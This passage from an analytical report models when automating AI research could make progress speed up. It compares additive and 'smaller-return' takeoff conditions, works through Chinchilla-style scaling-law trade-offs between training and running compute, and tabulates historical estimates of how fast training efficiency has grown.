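The calibration also contains a version of θ. Cunningham and colleagues count effective researchers as running compute multiplied by $C^{\gamma}$, where γ determines how many additional copies a more capable model is worth. An older study of the trade-off between training and running compute implies a γ of about 0.15 to 0.3. At those values, one point on the index is worth 16 to 35 per cent more copies. Doubling effective training compute adds about 4.5 points, which is worth roughly one to two doublings of the number of researchers, so θ is between about 1 and 2.

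This helps explain why the loop is still weak. If companies divide their research budgets efficiently, 1 per cent more AI researchers raises research by a percentage equal to the share of the budget spent on running them. The middle number is then γ multiplied by that share. With γ at 0.3, it would reach 0.15 once running AI researchers took up just over half of research spending. With γ at 0.15, it would fall slightly short even if running them took up the whole budget. The share is probably still small, so the threshold could become much easier to reach as companies automate more of the work, even if γ stays the same.

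#### Adding runtime efficiency

Better software for running models has no place in that calibration. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues add runtime efficiency as a second stock, so that better AI systems improve both efficiencies and a larger population of AI systems does too. The acceleration condition then has two terms, one for the original loop through capability and one for a loop in which capable systems cut running costs and the extra copies work on training. If the elasticities are constant and both efficiencies draw on the same research effort, the condition simplifies to the one derived above:

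$$\theta r_T + \frac{\theta r_T\, r_E}{1-r_E} > 1 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad r_E + \theta r_T > 1 \qquad (\text{for } r_E < 1)$$

In the earlier example, the original loop contributes 0.8 and the second loop 1.2. The total is 2.0 instead of 1.4 because this version measures the loops' strength on a different scale, but both totals cross 1 at the same point.

The appendix applies a more general result from *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026). The paper's model covers any number of technologies, where progress in one can speed up progress in others, and includes the additional research that a richer economy can pay for. In a simulation based on trends in AI, growth reaches a singularity within six years if AI does all software research and only 5 per cent of research in other sectors. Spillovers between sectors can therefore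 matter even when AI has automated very little research outside software, though this simulation no longer holds hardware fixed.

Either loop could weaken. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that many past algorithmic gains worked best, or only, in large training runs. In an extreme case, better algorithms would raise capability only if the developer also got more training compute. With a fixed stock of chips, the training term would then shrink towards zero. But researchers who expected no more chips would have a reason to look for methods that suit smaller runs. Past research may have favoured methods for large runs simply because compute was growing.

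The runtime loop depends on extra copies being useful for training research, and early evidence for this is poor. Cunningham and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train quickly. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress more or less stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements at an estimated labour cost of $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed. The agents' results come from one run on one task, so they are weak evidence about AI research in general. If the pattern is typical, though, runtime efficiency could accelerate while training efficiency does not. The same chips would then run a rapidly growing number of copies of a model that was hardly improving.

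## Theory: a model in which neither kind of gain can replace the other

In the two-stock model, having more copies can always make up for having weaker researchers, and vice versa. Tadepalli considers this implausible for AI research and proposes a different model, in which research consists of many tasks, all of them necessary, and AI can do only some of them. The pace of progress depends on how many of the tasks AI can do and how much work it does per chip on those tasks. In the long run neither can make up for the other, so progress keeps accelerating only if both improve fast enough.

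### Research as a set of tasks

Number the tasks from 0 to 1, with the ones that AI can do at the lower end. A fixed group of human researchers can work on any task. A fixed stock of chips can work only on tasks up to α, the automated task share, which Tadepalli calls capability. The work that gets done on task $i$ is

$$r(i)=\begin{cases}\ell(i)+\nu\,z(i) & \text{if } i\le\alpha\\[2pt] \ell(i) & \text{if } i>\alpha\end{cases}$$

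Here $\ell(i)$ is the number of people on the task, $z(i)$ is the running compute, and ν is efficiency, the amount of human work that one unit of compute replaces. Both α and ν depend on $A$, the level of AI technology:

$$\alpha = 1-A^{-\mu}, \qquad \nu = c\,A^{\eta}$$

If μ is 1, each doubling of $A$ halves the share of tasks that only people can do. If η is 1, each doubling of $A$ doubles the work that AI gets out of a chip ($c$ is a constant). $A$ itself follows the growth equation of the single-measure models, with the same parallel-work penalty, λ, and the same β for ideas getting harder to find:

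$$\dot{A} = \delta\,R^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}$$

What is new is the way the tasks combine into total research, $R$:

$$R=\left(\int_0^1 r(i)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\,di\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well extra work on one task makes up for too little work on another. It ranges from 0, where the most neglected task limits how far research can progress, to infinity, where the tasks are interchangeable and only the total amount of work matters. Tadepalli assumes a value between 0 and 1, which makes the tasks complements, and uses 0.61 as a central estimate.

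The arithmetic is easiest when σ is 0.5, because total research is then the harmonic mean of the work on the individual tasks. If every task starts with one unit of work and AI raises half of them to 100 units, total research rises from 1 to only 1.98. Even unlimited work on that half could not raise total research above 2.

### Two ceilings on research

Tadepalli assumes that the developer assigns people and compute to get as much research as possible. Let $L$ be the number of people and $Z$ the stock of running compute, so that $X=\nu Z$ is effective running compute, measured in human researchers. As long as AI has enough labour to cover the tasks it can do, all the people work on the remaining tasks. Each automated task then gets $X/\alpha$ of work and each of the others gets $L/(1-\alpha)$, so total research satisfies

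$$R^{-\rho}=\alpha\left(\frac{X}{\alpha}\right)^{-\rho}+(1-\alpha)\left(\frac{L}{1-\alpha}\right)^{-\rho}, \qquad \text{where } \rho=\frac{1-\sigma}{\sigma}$$

Once α passes $X/(L+X)$, AI labour is spread so thinly that some people are more useful back on the automated tasks. Total research is then $L+X$. The table shows total research under these formulas, measured in researchers, for a developer with 1,000 human researchers and a σ of 0.5.

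| Automated task share | AI labour worth 10,000 researchers | AI labour worth 100,000 researchers | Unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,640 | 3,960 | 4,000 |
| 80% | 9,620 | 21,600 | 25,000 |
| 90% | 10,990 | 55,200 | 100,000 |
| 99% | 11,000 | 101,000 | 10,000,000 |

Two ceilings account for the pattern:

$$R \le L+X \qquad\text{and}\qquad R \le \frac{L}{(1-\alpha)^{1/(1-\sigma)}}$$

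One limit is the total supply of labour, human and artificial. The other is the most research that the human-only tasks would permit if AI labour were unlimited. With half the tasks automated, for example, people can put twice as much work into each remaining task. Under the harmonic mean, total research can then reach twice the amount of work going into each of those tasks, which gives the 4,000 in the top row.

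### The two conditions

As technology improves, $X$ comes to dwarf the fixed number of people, so the labour ceiling eventually grows as $A^{\eta}$. The human-task ceiling grows as $A^{\mu/(1-\sigma)}$. Tadepalli proves that total research ends up growing in step with the slower of the two. Putting that into the growth equation gives, for large $A$,

$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} \;\propto\; A^{\,\lambda\min\left(\eta,\ \frac{\mu}{1-\sigma}\right)-\beta}$$

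Growth speeds up only if the exponent is positive, which requires both

$$\lambda\eta>\beta \qquad\text{and}\qquad \lambda\mu>(1-\sigma)\beta$$

Dividing each condition by its right-hand side turns them into returns that can be compared with 1:

$$r_E=\frac{\lambda\eta}{\beta}, \qquad r_C=\frac{\lambda\mu}{(1-\sigma)\beta}, \qquad \min(r_E,\,r_C)>1$$

The efficiency returns, $r_E$, are the number of times AI labour doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The capability returns, $r_C$, are the number of times the human-task ceiling doubles for the same increase in effort. If the smaller of the two is 1, growth settles at a constant rate, and if it is below 1, growth slows.

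**Efficiency without capability.** If only $r_E$ is above 1, the tasks left to people limit total research. In the top row of the table, ten times as much AI labour adds only 9 per cent to total research. Economists call this the Baumol effect. When some essential tasks get much cheaper and others do not, the others come to make up most of the total cost. The remedy is to automate more tasks, and the rate required depends heavily on σ. With no parallel-work penalty, each doubling of cumulative research has to remove 50 per cent of the remaining human-only tasks if σ is 0, about 29 per cent if σ is 0.5, and only 7 per cent if σ is 0.9.

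**Capability without efficiency.** The loop also fails if AI rapidly learns to do more tasks but gets no more efficient to run, though the reason is less obvious. In the left-hand column, raising the automated share from 50 to 80 per cent multiplies total research by 2.6. Raising it from 90 to 99 per cent adds almost nothing, because the same chips have to cover more tasks and the supply of labour doesn't grow. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth. In this kind of growth model, a research force of fixed size makes slower and slower progress as ideas get harder to find, and automating more tasks cannot enlarge the research force beyond $L+X$.

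### Adding the returns or taking the smaller

The example in the previous section had runtime returns of 0.6, training returns of 0.4 and an exchange rate of 2. The additive condition gave 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4, so progress accelerated, and each doubling of cumulative research took less time than the last. Now suppose that $r_E$ is 0.6 in Tadepalli's model, and that training gains only bring new tasks within AI's reach. The smaller return cannot exceed 0.6, so progress cannot keep accelerating, however fast capability improves. Each doubling eventually takes 32 per cent longer than the one before, as it would with no training gains at all.

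That comparison is about the long run. At any given moment, according to a formula in Tadepalli's proof, progress is accelerating if

$$w_E\,r_E+w_C\,r_C>1, \qquad\text{where } w_E+w_C\le 1$$

The weights depend on which ceiling currently limits research, and over time they shift towards the slower return. Tadepalli's model therefore averages the two returns (with a deduction for spreading compute over more tasks), whereas the earlier additive model adds them, with both weights fixed at 1.

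A loop that fails in the long run can still speed up for quite a while. For example, the developer in the top left of the table has half the tasks automated and AI labour worth 10,000 researchers. If $r_E$ is 0.6 and $r_C$ is 3, with no parallel-work penalty, people are the main constraint at first, so the left side of the condition is about 2.5. Progress accelerates until AI can do about 86 per cent of the tasks, when technology is growing 1.8 times as fast as at the start. After that, AI labour becomes the main constraint and growth slows permanently. An observer who measured only the early phase could easily conclude that the acceleration was self-sustaining.

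Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar pattern, which they call growth spurts. In their framework, feedback loops add up at any one moment, but the strength of each loop can change. Suppose the compute for a training run is the sum of what two processes use, and AI can improve only one of them. Once that process uses almost no compute, improving it further saves almost nothing, and the loop through it fades. A loop also fades when there is little room for improvement. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can improve by at most a factor of two. The additive condition is therefore a good guide as long as the elasticities stay roughly constant, and the disagreement is over how long they will.

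The two models also have different implications for slowing AI progress. Under the additive condition, lowering either term by the same amount has the same effect, whereas in Tadepalli's model, lowering the larger return has no long-run effect until it drops below the smaller one. Tadepalli therefore suggests that regulators focus on efficiency, which is the more likely bottleneck according to the calibration.

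### A crowd of students and one star researcher

Tadepalli supports the assumption of complementary tasks with an example. He finds it hard to believe that any number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. But some number of them would have to if a single number could represent research labour.

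The parallel-work penalty does not solve the problem, because a large enough class can still keep up with Radford. If he makes progress 100 times as fast as a single student, a λ of 0.6 raises the number of students needed from 100 to about 2,150.

In Tadepalli's model, the answer depends on what the students lack. If none of them can think of a worthwhile research direction, that task stays undone however many enrol, and they hit the human-task ceiling. If each student can do it, even badly, their efforts add up within the task, and enough of them can match Radford. Tadepalli accepts this substitution within a single task, so the example supports the new model only for abilities that the weaker researcher lacks completely.

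Many abilities, however, are partial. If a system solves a problem one time in ten, running more copies can make the ability nearly complete, provided somebody can easily recognise the right answer. For such tasks, more copies substitute for capability quite well, and a sharp line at α exaggerates the difference between what AI can and cannot do. The line is more realistic for choosing a research programme, where it may take months to find out whether the choice was good. Easy checking isn't always enough, though. The agents in the NanoGPT experiment that Cunningham and colleagues cite could time every attempt and still stalled. A human-task ceiling would produce a stall like this, but one run isn't enough to determine σ.

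Complementarity between tasks explains only the capability condition. If σ were 1 or more, that condition would always hold, but the efficiency condition would still have to be met, because total research cannot exceed $L+X$ at any value of σ. This limit follows from how the model classifies gains. Automating a task allows AI labour to be used on it but does not increase the total amount of AI labour, and any improvement in how well AI does its existing tasks counts as efficiency.

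### Why capability is not training efficiency

The model's capability and efficiency conditions don't correspond to the training efficiency and runtime efficiency channels. Training efficiency is a reduction in compute, while capability in this model is a share of tasks. Training gains probably drive much of the growth in that share, since a better-trained model can often do things its predecessor couldn't. But the share can also rise when a developer buys more training compute, builds better tools around the model, or lets it reason for longer.

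Training gains can also raise ν, for instance through better code or smaller models. This affects the example above, which failed only because the whole training gain went into new tasks. Let φ be the proportion of the gain, measured in doublings, that goes into better or cheaper work on tasks AI can already do. The efficiency condition is then

$$r_E + \varphi\,\theta\,r_T > 1$$

where $r_E$ now covers only gains in runtime efficiency, as in the previous section. With the same numbers this is 0.6 + 0.8φ > 1, which holds if φ is above one half. The loop then accelerates, provided that the rest of the training gain expands the automated share fast enough.

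So returns still add within the tasks that AI can do, and the rule of the smaller return applies between improving at those tasks and becoming able to do more of them. Nobody has measured φ. φ also matters for Tadepalli's policy suggestion, because an efficiency limit that covered only the cost of running models would miss the training gains that improve work on existing tasks.

### What the model leaves out

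The formula for α approaches 1 but never reaches it, so AI never fully automates research. Eth and Davidson start from full automation and examine what happens next. Tadepalli drops that premise so that the conditions can depend on the speed of automation, which researchers can observe today. As a result, the model cannot describe a world in which AI does everything. If α did reach 1, the human-task ceiling would disappear and only the efficiency condition would remain.

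The model also makes an optimistic assumption about how well human researchers can be reassigned. When AI can do 99 per cent of the tasks, all 1,000 researchers move to the last 1 per cent, and each of those tasks gets 100 times as much human work as before automation. The parallel-work penalty applies to research as a whole, so the model includes no extra loss from concentrating people on a few tasks. If choosing research directions were among the last human jobs, 1,000 people might not do it much better than ten. The human-task ceiling would then rise more slowly than the formula implies.

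In this model, AI that surpasses the best people at a task counts only as more efficient at that task. Tadepalli acknowledges that this leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman judgement about what to work on, which is prominent in other forecasts. The omission could be large. Suppose AI can do virtually all research, σ is 0.5, and choosing directions makes up 1 per cent of the work. If AI became infinitely productive at choosing directions, total research in the model would rise by only about 2 per cent, since the main benefit would be to free up compute for other tasks. In reality, good judgement might double the value of all the other work by steering it towards better ideas, which would multiply the output of the whole research force, as quality does in the two-stock model.

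If both conditions hold in Tadepalli's model, technology also becomes infinite in finite time. This singularity depends on improvements taking effect immediately, so Ord's argument about generation times counts against it here too, but not against the two conditions for speeding up.

The model's most serious omission may be compute for experiments. It assigns all compute to running automated researchers, assumes they need none to test their ideas, and sets no limit on training compute. If more researchers have to share the same chips for experiments, extra AI labour could lose much of its value even while both returns are above 1. Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how easily labour can replace research compute, with results that range from quite easily to not at all. Tadepalli describes the model as a theory of what AI labour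 can contribute, which leaves open how much of that labour would be useful with a fixed stock of chips.

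## Scaling-law calculations: turning a training gain into a cheaper model

The takeoff models in the previous sections give training efficiency and runtime efficiency separate terms, but one improvement in training can change both. If researchers find a way to reach the same capability with a smaller model, each copy also costs less to run. How much less depends on how developers choose a model's size. The main evidence comes from scaling laws, which are formulas that researchers fit to many training runs to predict a model's quality from its size and training data.

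### The compute-optimal rule

For a model with $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens of training data,

$$\text{training compute} \approx 6ND, \qquad \text{running compute per token} \approx 2N$$

To process a token, a model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training adds a step that calculates how to adjust each parameter. This takes about four more operations, for a total of about six per parameter for each token. Using more training data increases the compute needed to train the model but not the compute needed to run it afterwards.

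With a fixed budget, a developer can train a large model on little data or a small model on a lot. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, looked for the best split by training more than 400 language models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. Three ways of analysing the results agreed that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate, so each grows roughly as the square root of training compute:

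$$N \propto C^{0.5}, \qquad D \propto C^{0.5}$$

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" estimates that the optimal number of parameters grows in proportion to training compute raised to a power between 0.46 and 0.50. An influential 2020 study, "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models", had put that exponent at 0.73. With ten times the compute, the optimal model would be 5.4 times as large under the 2020 estimate, but only about 3.2 times as large with an exponent of 0.50.

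Hoffmann and colleagues tested the rule with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. It used as much training compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tests and needed a quarter as much compute per token to run.

Later work changed the numbers in the formula but not the square-root rule. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla scaling*, reconstructed the data from the published plots and found that one of the three analyses fitted them poorly and contradicted the ratio of 20 to 1. Their corrected formula predicts a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token:

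$$L = 1.8172 + \frac{482.01}{N^{0.3478}} + \frac{2085.43}{D^{0.3658}}$$

This implies a parameter exponent of 0.51, in line with the other two analyses. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found that the original parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15 per cent, but that the best ratio of tokens to parameters stayed near 20 with each set of counts. The calculations below that refer to "the corrected formula" are this report's own and start from 20 tokens per parameter.

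### What a fourfold training gain does to running cost

Suppose researchers find an improvement that produces a model as good as Chinchilla with a quarter of the training compute. Training compute depends on parameters multiplied by tokens, so the saving can come from fewer parameters, fewer tokens, or both. Cleaner data might let the same model learn as much from a quarter of the tokens, and a better architecture might perform as well with a quarter of the parameters.

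The developer can keep the saving or spend the original budget on a better model. In the second case, the gain is equivalent to four times as much training compute, so by the square-root rule the better model has twice the parameters and twice the training tokens of the cheaper one. The figures in the table are this report's own calculations.

| What the 4x gain saves | Model of the same capability | Its running cost | Better model, at the original training compute | Its running cost |
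|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 70bn parameters, 0.35tn tokens | Unchanged | 140bn parameters, 0.7tn tokens | Doubled |
| Data and parameters equally | 35bn parameters, 0.7tn tokens | Halved | 70bn parameters, 1.4tn tokens | Unchanged |
| Parameters only | 17.5bn parameters, 1.4tn tokens | Quartered | 35bn parameters, 2.8tn tokens | Halved |

More generally, let $s$ be the share of the gain, measured in doublings, that also lowers running cost. The three rows have an $s$ of 0, ½ and 1. A training gain of $G$ divides running cost by $G^{s}$ if capability stays fixed, and multiplies it by $G^{1/2-s}$ if the developer uses the gain to build a better model. Code that speeds up training and running equally has an $s$ of 1, as in the bottom row, and code that speeds up only training has an $s$ of 0, as in the top row.

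Forethought needs a conversion of this kind to estimate r from runtime efficiency alone. Davidson and Houlden write there that, by the logic of the Chinchilla paper, a fourfold training gain raises runtime efficiency by between 2x and 4x. Their reasoning is that if a model can be $Z$ times smaller, it also needs $Z$ times less data, so training becomes $Z^2$ times cheaper while running becomes $Z$ times cheaper. Other improvements, they add, often speed up training and running by similar amounts. The first case is the middle row of the table and the second is the bottom row. (*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses the same two conversions.)

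This reasoning doesn't cover the top row. The statement fails whenever $s$ is below ½, as it is for removing duplicated text, choosing better data, and training methods that learn more from each token. The compute-optimal rule describes how to divide a budget using today's methods, but it doesn't predict whether the next method will save data or parameters. The statement also assumes capability stays fixed. If the developer uses the gain to train a better model, running cost falls by half at best.

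Runtime gains can also exceed the range. By the corrected formula, a compute-optimal model as good as Gopher would have about 46 billion parameters and need half of Gopher's training compute. Because Gopher was far too large for its training data, a 2x training gain would have come with a sixfold cut in the compute needed to run the model. Developers who already follow the compute-optimal rule cannot repeat this gain.

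The table also changes the additive condition for acceleration, which assumed that a better model costs no more to run. When a developer spends a doubling of training efficiency on quality, the number of copies that fit on the same chips changes by $s-\tfrac12$ doublings. The condition becomes

$$r_E + \left(\theta + s - \tfrac12\right) r_T > 1$$

where $r_E$ counts only gains that leave training unaffected. In the earlier example, with runtime returns of 0.6, training returns of 0.4 and an exchange rate of 2, the left side is 1.2, 1.4 or 1.6 for the three rows. The original condition is therefore exact for the middle row. If the developer instead holds capability fixed and takes the whole gain as extra copies, the left side is $r_E + s\,r_T$, which cannot exceed 1.0 in the example. Quality is the better use of a training gain if θ is above ½, leaving aside the training compute that the cheaper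 model frees up. This θ has to compare equal numbers of copies. The exchange rate in Cunningham and colleagues' calibration is per unit of running compute, so it already allows for larger models costing more to run.

### Training a smaller model for longer

A developer can also lower running cost without any new idea by over-training, which means training a smaller model on more data than the compute-optimal rule recommends. Meta's LLaMA-3 8B had about 1,900 training tokens per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). By the corrected formula, a compute-optimal model of the same quality would have had about 34 billion parameters and used a fifth of the training compute, but it would have needed four times as much compute to run. Distillation and quantisation can also make models cheaper to run.

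Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, worked out when over-training pays. They fixed the quality of the model and minimised the total compute over its lifetime:

$$6ND_{\text{training}} + 2ND_{\text{running}}$$

If people will use a model for far fewer tokens than it was trained on, the ordinary rule is close to optimal. The more they will use it, the stronger the case for over-training, which means training a smaller model on more data. A developer who wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter model and expects 2 trillion tokens of use can save 17 per cent of total compute by training a 7-billion-parameter model on more data. If the developer wants the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model and expects 10 trillion tokens of use, the best choice is a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times the data, which saves 28 per cent.

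These figures use the original formula, which Besiroglu and colleagues later corrected. With the corrected formula, the second case calls for a slightly smaller model, with about 11.5 billion parameters, and the saving rises to about 42 per cent. However, the formula may overestimate the benefit of extra data. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with up to 6 billion parameters and found that scaling laws fitted only to runs with ordinary amounts of data overestimate the benefit of much longer training.

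The first steps of over-training are remarkably cheap, because small departures from the optimal size waste little compute:

| Training compute, relative to a compute-optimal model of equal quality | Reduction in running cost (corrected formula) |
|---|---|
| 2x | 2.9x |
| 4x | 3.9x |
| 10x | 4.7x |
| Unlimited | 6.8x |

This partly supports the 2x to 4x statement for gains that save only data. A developer who starts with a compute-optimal model can use a fourfold gain to train a smaller model for longer, with the same training compute and capability, and make it 3.9 times cheaper to run. The saving can be much smaller for a developer who already over-trains heavily. One who had over-trained by a factor of four would make the model only another 1.3 times cheaper to run.

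It is unclear whether there really is a smallest usable size. The formula implies one because extra data cannot remove the error from having too few parameters. Sardana and colleagues saw no plateau when they trained their smallest model (150 million parameters) on 10,000 tokens per parameter, but they tested the larger ones only up to 1,000.

### The range of the trade-off

Over-training is one of several ways to exchange training compute for running compute. In *Trading off compute in training and inference*, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) estimated how far each method can go, setting the limit at the point where saving another 1 per cent of one kind of compute would require over 6 per cent more of the other.

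| Technique | Range in training compute | Range in running compute |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the ratio of data to parameters | 16x | 5x |
| Pruning (removing parameters after training) | about 10x | about 10x |
| Searching ahead in a board game | 40x | 40x |
| Many attempts, answers expensive to check | 10x | 28x |
| Many attempts, answers cheap to check | 1,000x | 1,000,000x |

Villalobos and Atkinson's rule of thumb is that each technique can cut one kind of compute by about a factor of ten while increasing the other by somewhat more than a factor of ten. Combining techniques might raise the saving to a factor of 100 to 1,000, but probably no further, because the savings from many of them overlap. The huge range in the last row applies to tasks such as writing a program that must pass automatic tests, and they doubt that many economically important tasks are like that.

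The first row also depends on the uncorrected formula. With the corrected formula, the same cut-off is reached with about 10x more training compute, which reduces runtime compute by a factor of 4.7. The pruning estimate comes from image models. To remove 90 per cent of the parameters, researchers delete a fifth of the remaining parameters in each round and then retrain the model. The whole process takes about 4.5 times the original training compute.

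*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the AI safety research institute MIRI, later compared the general estimate with newer models on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. To score 70 per cent, a model with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens instead of 111,300, or about 14 times as many. MIRI considers this consistent with Villalobos and Atkinson's range of 10x to 100x. But the comparison counts tokens, not compute, and a model with less training compute is usually smaller. If both models followed the square-root rule, each token would take about 3.2 times less compute, so the smaller model would need only about 4.5 times as much running compute, which is less than the range suggests.

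### How developers divide their compute

The trade-off gives developers a reason to use similar amounts of compute for training and running models. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* considers a company that uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for running. If ten times more training compute cuts the compute needed for running by a factor of ten, the company can deliver the same service with 10 units of each, a total of 20 instead of 101. At this one-to-one exchange rate, total compute is lowest when the two amounts are equal. A somewhat different rate would shift the best split, but only an extreme rate would make one amount far larger than the other.

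The estimate that OpenAI used about 44 per cent of its chips to run models in 2025 is weak support for rough parity, because the remainder includes experiments, which the argument leaves out. The argument also fails once a company has exhausted the available trades. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns* notes that these trades work only within a limited range, often a few factors of ten.

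By the corrected formula, a developer who expects to spend as much compute running a model as training it would minimise total compute by training on about 140 tokens per parameter. LLaMA-3 8B's 1,900 tokens per parameter would minimise total compute only if running the model took about four times as much compute as training it. In a software intelligence explosion, a developer might replace its models every few months or weeks. The savings from running a smaller model would then have less time to offset the extra compute used in over-training, so the best choice would shift back towards larger models that take more compute to run.

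Allowing repeated attempts, by contrast, favours smaller models. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, extended the scaling law to include the number of answers a model generates for each problem. With a fixed budget for running, a model half the size can make twice as many attempts. They fitted the law to 106 small models on eight tasks and found that the best model is far smaller, and trained on far more data per parameter, than it would be under the ordinary rule. To test this, they built heavily over-trained models, which outperformed compute-optimal ones and kept their advantage after further training on example answers. However, all the models had fewer than 1 billion parameters, and the measure counts a problem as solved if any attempt is correct, whereas an automated researcher would also have to recognise the correct attempt.

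### Models that use only some of their parameters

The calculations so far assume a dense model, which uses every parameter for every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides much of its network into blocks called experts and sends each token to only a few of them. Its running cost depends on its active parameters, which *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) defines as those a token uses, excluding the ones that convert tokens into numbers. The $N$ in the cost formulas therefore becomes the number of active parameters, but quality also depends on the total number.

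*Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) reports 446 experiments in which the best share of active parameters fell as total parameters grew. Developers can therefore enlarge a mixture-of-experts model without a proportional rise in running cost. The design also saves training compute. In *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025), a mixture-of-experts model matched a dense model trained with $10^{20}$ FLOP while using 40 per cent less training compute. If that saving came from cutting data and active parameters by equal proportions, running cost would drop by 23 per cent, and if it came entirely from cutting active parameters, by 40 per cent.

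That budget is nearly 6,000 times smaller than Chinchilla's, and Hoffmann and colleagues cited evidence in 2022 that the advantage shrinks in very large models. However, *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) cites tests beyond 50 billion parameters in which these models matched or beat dense ones with similar or less active compute. The chips must still hold all the experts in memory, and Epoch AI notes that memory bandwidth may limit running models more than training them. The number of automated researchers the same chips can run may therefore rise by a smaller factor than arithmetic per token falls.

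## Historical data and retraining experiments: how fast training efficiency has grown

The effect of training efficiency gains on a takeoff depends on how fast they arrive and how developers use them. Researchers have estimated the rate by retraining old models, fitting statistical models to published results, and tracking benchmark scores. Their central estimates range from less than 2x to about 20x a year. Part of the spread comes from disagreement about what produced the gains, which matters a great deal if the stock of chips stops growing.

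### Fixed targets and regressions

The most direct way to measure growth in training efficiency is to fix a performance target and see how much compute newer methods need to reach it. Hernandez and Brown did this for image recognition in a 2020 OpenAI study, the source of the 16-month doubling time quoted earlier. They re-implemented popular open-source models and trained them to match AlexNet, the best classifier of 2012 on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. By 2019, the compute required had fallen 44-fold.

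Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) instead fitted a statistical model, based on scaling laws, to progress on ImageNet. They found that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every 9 months, with a 95 per cent interval that Tadepalli reports as 4 to 25 months. The interval includes OpenAI's 16 months, so the two results may differ only by chance. But OpenAI kept the target at AlexNet's level, so it compared later methods on smaller and smaller training runs. If newer methods help large runs more than small ones, that design would understate progress at the frontier.

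The most widely used figure for language models comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They collected over 400 models from about 200 papers and tests of their own, and found the necessary information for 231, published between 2012 and 2023. For each they had a loss on one of three standard collections of text, the number of parameters $N$, the number of training tokens $D$, and the date. They then fitted a scaling law in which parameters and data both become more productive over time:

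$$L = \frac{a}{(N e^{nt})^{p}} + \frac{b}{(D e^{dt})^{q}}$$

Here $t$ is time in years, and $n$ and $d$ are the yearly growth rates of parameter efficiency and data efficiency. Training compute is proportional to $N \times D$, so training efficiency grows at the rate $n+d$. The fitted value of $n+d$ is about 0.99, so the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every 8.4 months (95 per cent interval 4.5 to 14.3), or falls about 2.7-fold a year.

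Ho and colleagues tried around 90 versions of the model and kept one that predicted left-out data well. Pooling the ten best versions gave an estimate of 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6. The larger problem is that developers adopted better methods and bigger training runs at the same time, which makes it hard to separate their effects. The regression also assumes that all developers have equally good software on any given date. Parker Whitfill has argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that true progress might be as much as nine times slower.

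The split between $n$ and $d$ matters for running costs. Between an early Transformer from 2018 and Gopher in 2021, Ho and colleagues attribute 11.3 per cent of the improvement to data efficiency and only 1.5 per cent to parameter efficiency, with larger models and datasets accounting for the rest. Saving only data doesn't change the running cost at a given capability, so these figures suggest that most of the historical training gain did little to increase the number of copies that can be run. This evidence is weak, because small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the split.

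### Benchmark scores and the case for better data

More recent estimates use benchmark scores, which also capture some of the work done after the main training phase. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a December 2025 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, puts many benchmarks on one scale of capability. According to Epoch AI, its main method gives a 6x gain per year, with intervals for different model families from 2x to 50x. Other methods in the paper give 10x and 20x.

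Tadepalli reports that software added 0.30 units a year on this scale and extra compute added 0.27. If training compute grew 4.5-fold a year, software progress had the same effect as multiplying compute by $4.5^{0.30/0.27}$, or about 5.3, each year, which is close to the published figure.

Aaron Scher of MIRI measured how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing capability falls, which people often call catch-up progress. He picked a capability level, found the models that reached it with less and less compute, and drew a line through them. His median result was 16x a year, and his overall guess was 20x, with an 80 per cent interval of 2x to 200x. Because there are so few models near each level, the line can be extremely steep. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. A line through those two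 models implies a fivefold gain every month, or more than 200-million-fold a year.

| Estimate | What stays fixed | Yearly gain in training efficiency | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2020 | AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet | 1.7x | not given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022 | Accuracy on ImageNet | 2.5x | 1.4x to 8x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss on standard texts | 2.7x | 1.8x to 6.3x |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, 2025 | Combined benchmark score | 6x | 2x to 50x |
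| Scher, 2025 | Capability level | 20x | 2x to 200x |

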